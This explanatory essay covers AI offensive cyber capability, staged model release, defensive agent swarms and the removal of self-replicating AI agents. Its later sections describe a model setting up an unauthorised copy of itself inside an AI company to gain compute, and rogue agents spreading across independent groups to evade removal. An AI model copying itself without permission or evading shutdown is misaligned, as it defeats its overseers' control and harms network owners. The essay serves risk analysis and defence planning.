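AI has become very good at finding software flaws that people had missed, which helps defenders if they find the flaws before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti cite a two-week project with Mozilla in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Fourteen were serious, equal to about a fifth of the serious flaws that Firefox's developers had fixed in the previous year. Anthropic also reported in February 2026 that the same model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

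Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Human experts and automated tools had been searching this kind of software for decades, so AI can evidently repair old weaknesses that they had missed.

AI models became better at attacking slightly later, but the improvement was just as large. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

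In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported a test of whether AI could break into an entire simulated company network. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April.

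In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The median run cost $168, which would not deter many attackers.

The test still left out much of what would slow an attacker down. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test also did not require the models to copy themselves. Both models run on OpenAI's systems, so a worm that used them would depend on OpenAI's continued service. An equally capable open-weight model would remove that protection.

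AI models seem to have improved much less at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an AI security company, reports an average success rate of 100% on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, Astra scored 52%, against 51% for Sol. Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. If the gap between these skills persists, defenders who monitor their machines have a better chance against a spreading AI than those who rely on keeping intruders out.

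Whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall depends partly on whether both find the same flaws. If they do, each repair removes a flaw that an attacker could have used. People who use similar models may well find similar flaws, but Halstead and Righetti note that different models and instructions could lead to different ones. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in a program and an attacker has independently found ten, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten still works.

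AI helps people write exploits and patches faster, but it does less to speed up installing the patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after its release. Attackers can also study each patch that defenders release in that period.

After that, defenders may gain the advantage, because they can use AI to check software before selling it. Halstead and Righetti expect these checks to start helping 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool comes out, as people replace old software with versions that AI has checked. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, but many household devices will keep their old software until someone throws them away.

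### What a four-month head start would achieve

One way to favour defenders is to give them a powerful model before everyone else. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) about this from July 2025 to January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

The respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. If anyone could download that AI without safeguards, the median expert estimated a 41% chance that a destructive worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, 3.5 times the expert's estimate without the new ability. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled, but only to 15%.

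The median expert's estimate of total expected damage for the year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the lower figures implausibly high, because major destructive worms caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average from 2009 to 2025. The relative increases are therefore more useful than the totals, though with so few respondents neither is precise.

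The survey then compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. In one, companies would keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse harmful requests. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations that pay researchers to find flaws would get the unrestricted model four months before the public could download it.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed strongly about how much. They generally expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Many worried that more capable groups would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others.

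Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough, because defenders have so much software to check and might find more flaws than they could fix. Patching times support this doubt. If a patch takes three months to reach 90% of machines, defenders must find and fix a flaw in the first month for most machines to be protected by release. If installation took two weeks, they would have about three and a half months to do this.

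Some respondents also argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos by first giving access only to about 150 vetted organisations, without releasing the model's weights.

The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster expected it around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts, which were made before Mythos, look conservative. They also find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model without safeguards would reach that level if it were as capable as Mythos.

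### An artificial immune system

Another proposal is to build defensive agents that work together like an immune system. Immune cells travel through the body looking for signs of infection, and multiply when they find any. Some remain afterwards, so the body can respond faster to the same infection next time. Defensive agents could similarly patrol networks, isolate infected machines and share what they learn about an attacker, without waiting for a person to approve each step.

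The comparison with ecosystems' defences is attractive because it suggests that defenders could respond as fast as the AI spreads. People could not have responded that fast to the Slammer worm. Defensive agents could also adapt to a worm whose copies all look different.

Immune cells develop inside the body, other cells recognise them, and the bloodstream carries them almost everywhere. A defensive agent on the internet has none of these advantages. Computer owners have good reason to refuse it access, as they would any unfamiliar program. The Welchia worm entered computers without permission in order to repair them, and it did serious damage.

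If defensive agents had to compete with hostile ones for computing power, they would have the added burden of doing something useful, while hostile agents could put all their effort into surviving and spreading. Defence imposes the same kind of burden in Koonin and colleagues' model of parasites.

People could make up for both disadvantages. They could pay for defensive agents' computing power and cut off hostile agents' money and hosting. A trusted organisation could also give each defensive agent a digital signature that proved its identity and expired after a fixed time, so that model providers and security companies would know not to block it. A simple password would be much weaker, because one leak would let hostile agents pose as defenders.

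Defensive agents can go wrong, just as immune cells can turn cancerous or attack healthy tissue. An agent that copied itself without permission could become another replicator to remove, and one that mistook normal activity for an attack could shut down a hospital's computers. It would be safer not to let such agents reproduce. A company could instead install a fixed number of them on its own machines, with privileges similar to those immune cells have in the body. This approach would not cover television boxes and neglected servers that have no one to install the agents.

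### Removing the last copies

Copies are easiest to remove while they are all still inside the company that developed the model, because the company controls every machine they run on. Some replicators may start there. Robert Wiblin, discussing a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that a model might set up an unauthorised copy inside an AI company because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power often helps.

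Once copies have spread widely, finding them all may be impractical. An AI could operate as many separate groups, each with its own machines, money and security methods, so that finding one would reveal little about the others. Governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks that work this way. If investigators had a 95% chance of finding each of 100 independent groups, they would have about a 0.6% chance of finding all of them.

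Keeping so many groups independent would take considerable skill. If they all used the same model, a method for finding one group might well work on others. The authorities may also gain an advantage over time. If rogue agents became a serious problem, governments would probably watch sales of powerful GPUs more closely, which would make it harder for the agents to grow.

A population of AI agents that nobody can eliminate may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. An agent might survive for years by running scams and stealing computing power without becoming capable enough to threaten a government. The difficulty of shutting down such agents is a reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't by itself make them the most urgent danger from AI.

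The botnet Emotet returned less than a year after police took it down. It spread mainly through malicious email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and arrested some of the people involved. They then used the servers to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. By November, another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled.

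The operation removed nearly all the existing infections and kept Emotet away for about ten months. But some of the people who could rebuild the botnet were still free to do so. Restarting an AI replicator could be even easier than rebuilding Emotet. The model would be available to download, so anyone who had kept the agent's small files could release it again. A household replicator would also have no central servers to seize.

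Anthropic accepts that such replicators might be permanent. It recommends making systems harder to infect, but also advises people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

In such a world, the speed of cleaning would largely determine how many devices were infected at any time. Suppose a household replicator doubles every three days when vulnerable devices are plentiful, and cleaned devices can catch it again. If devices stay infected for 30 days on average, the infected share settles at about 86% of vulnerable devices. If internet providers cut the average to six days, the share settles at about 28%. If they cut it below 4.3 days, the replicator dies out.
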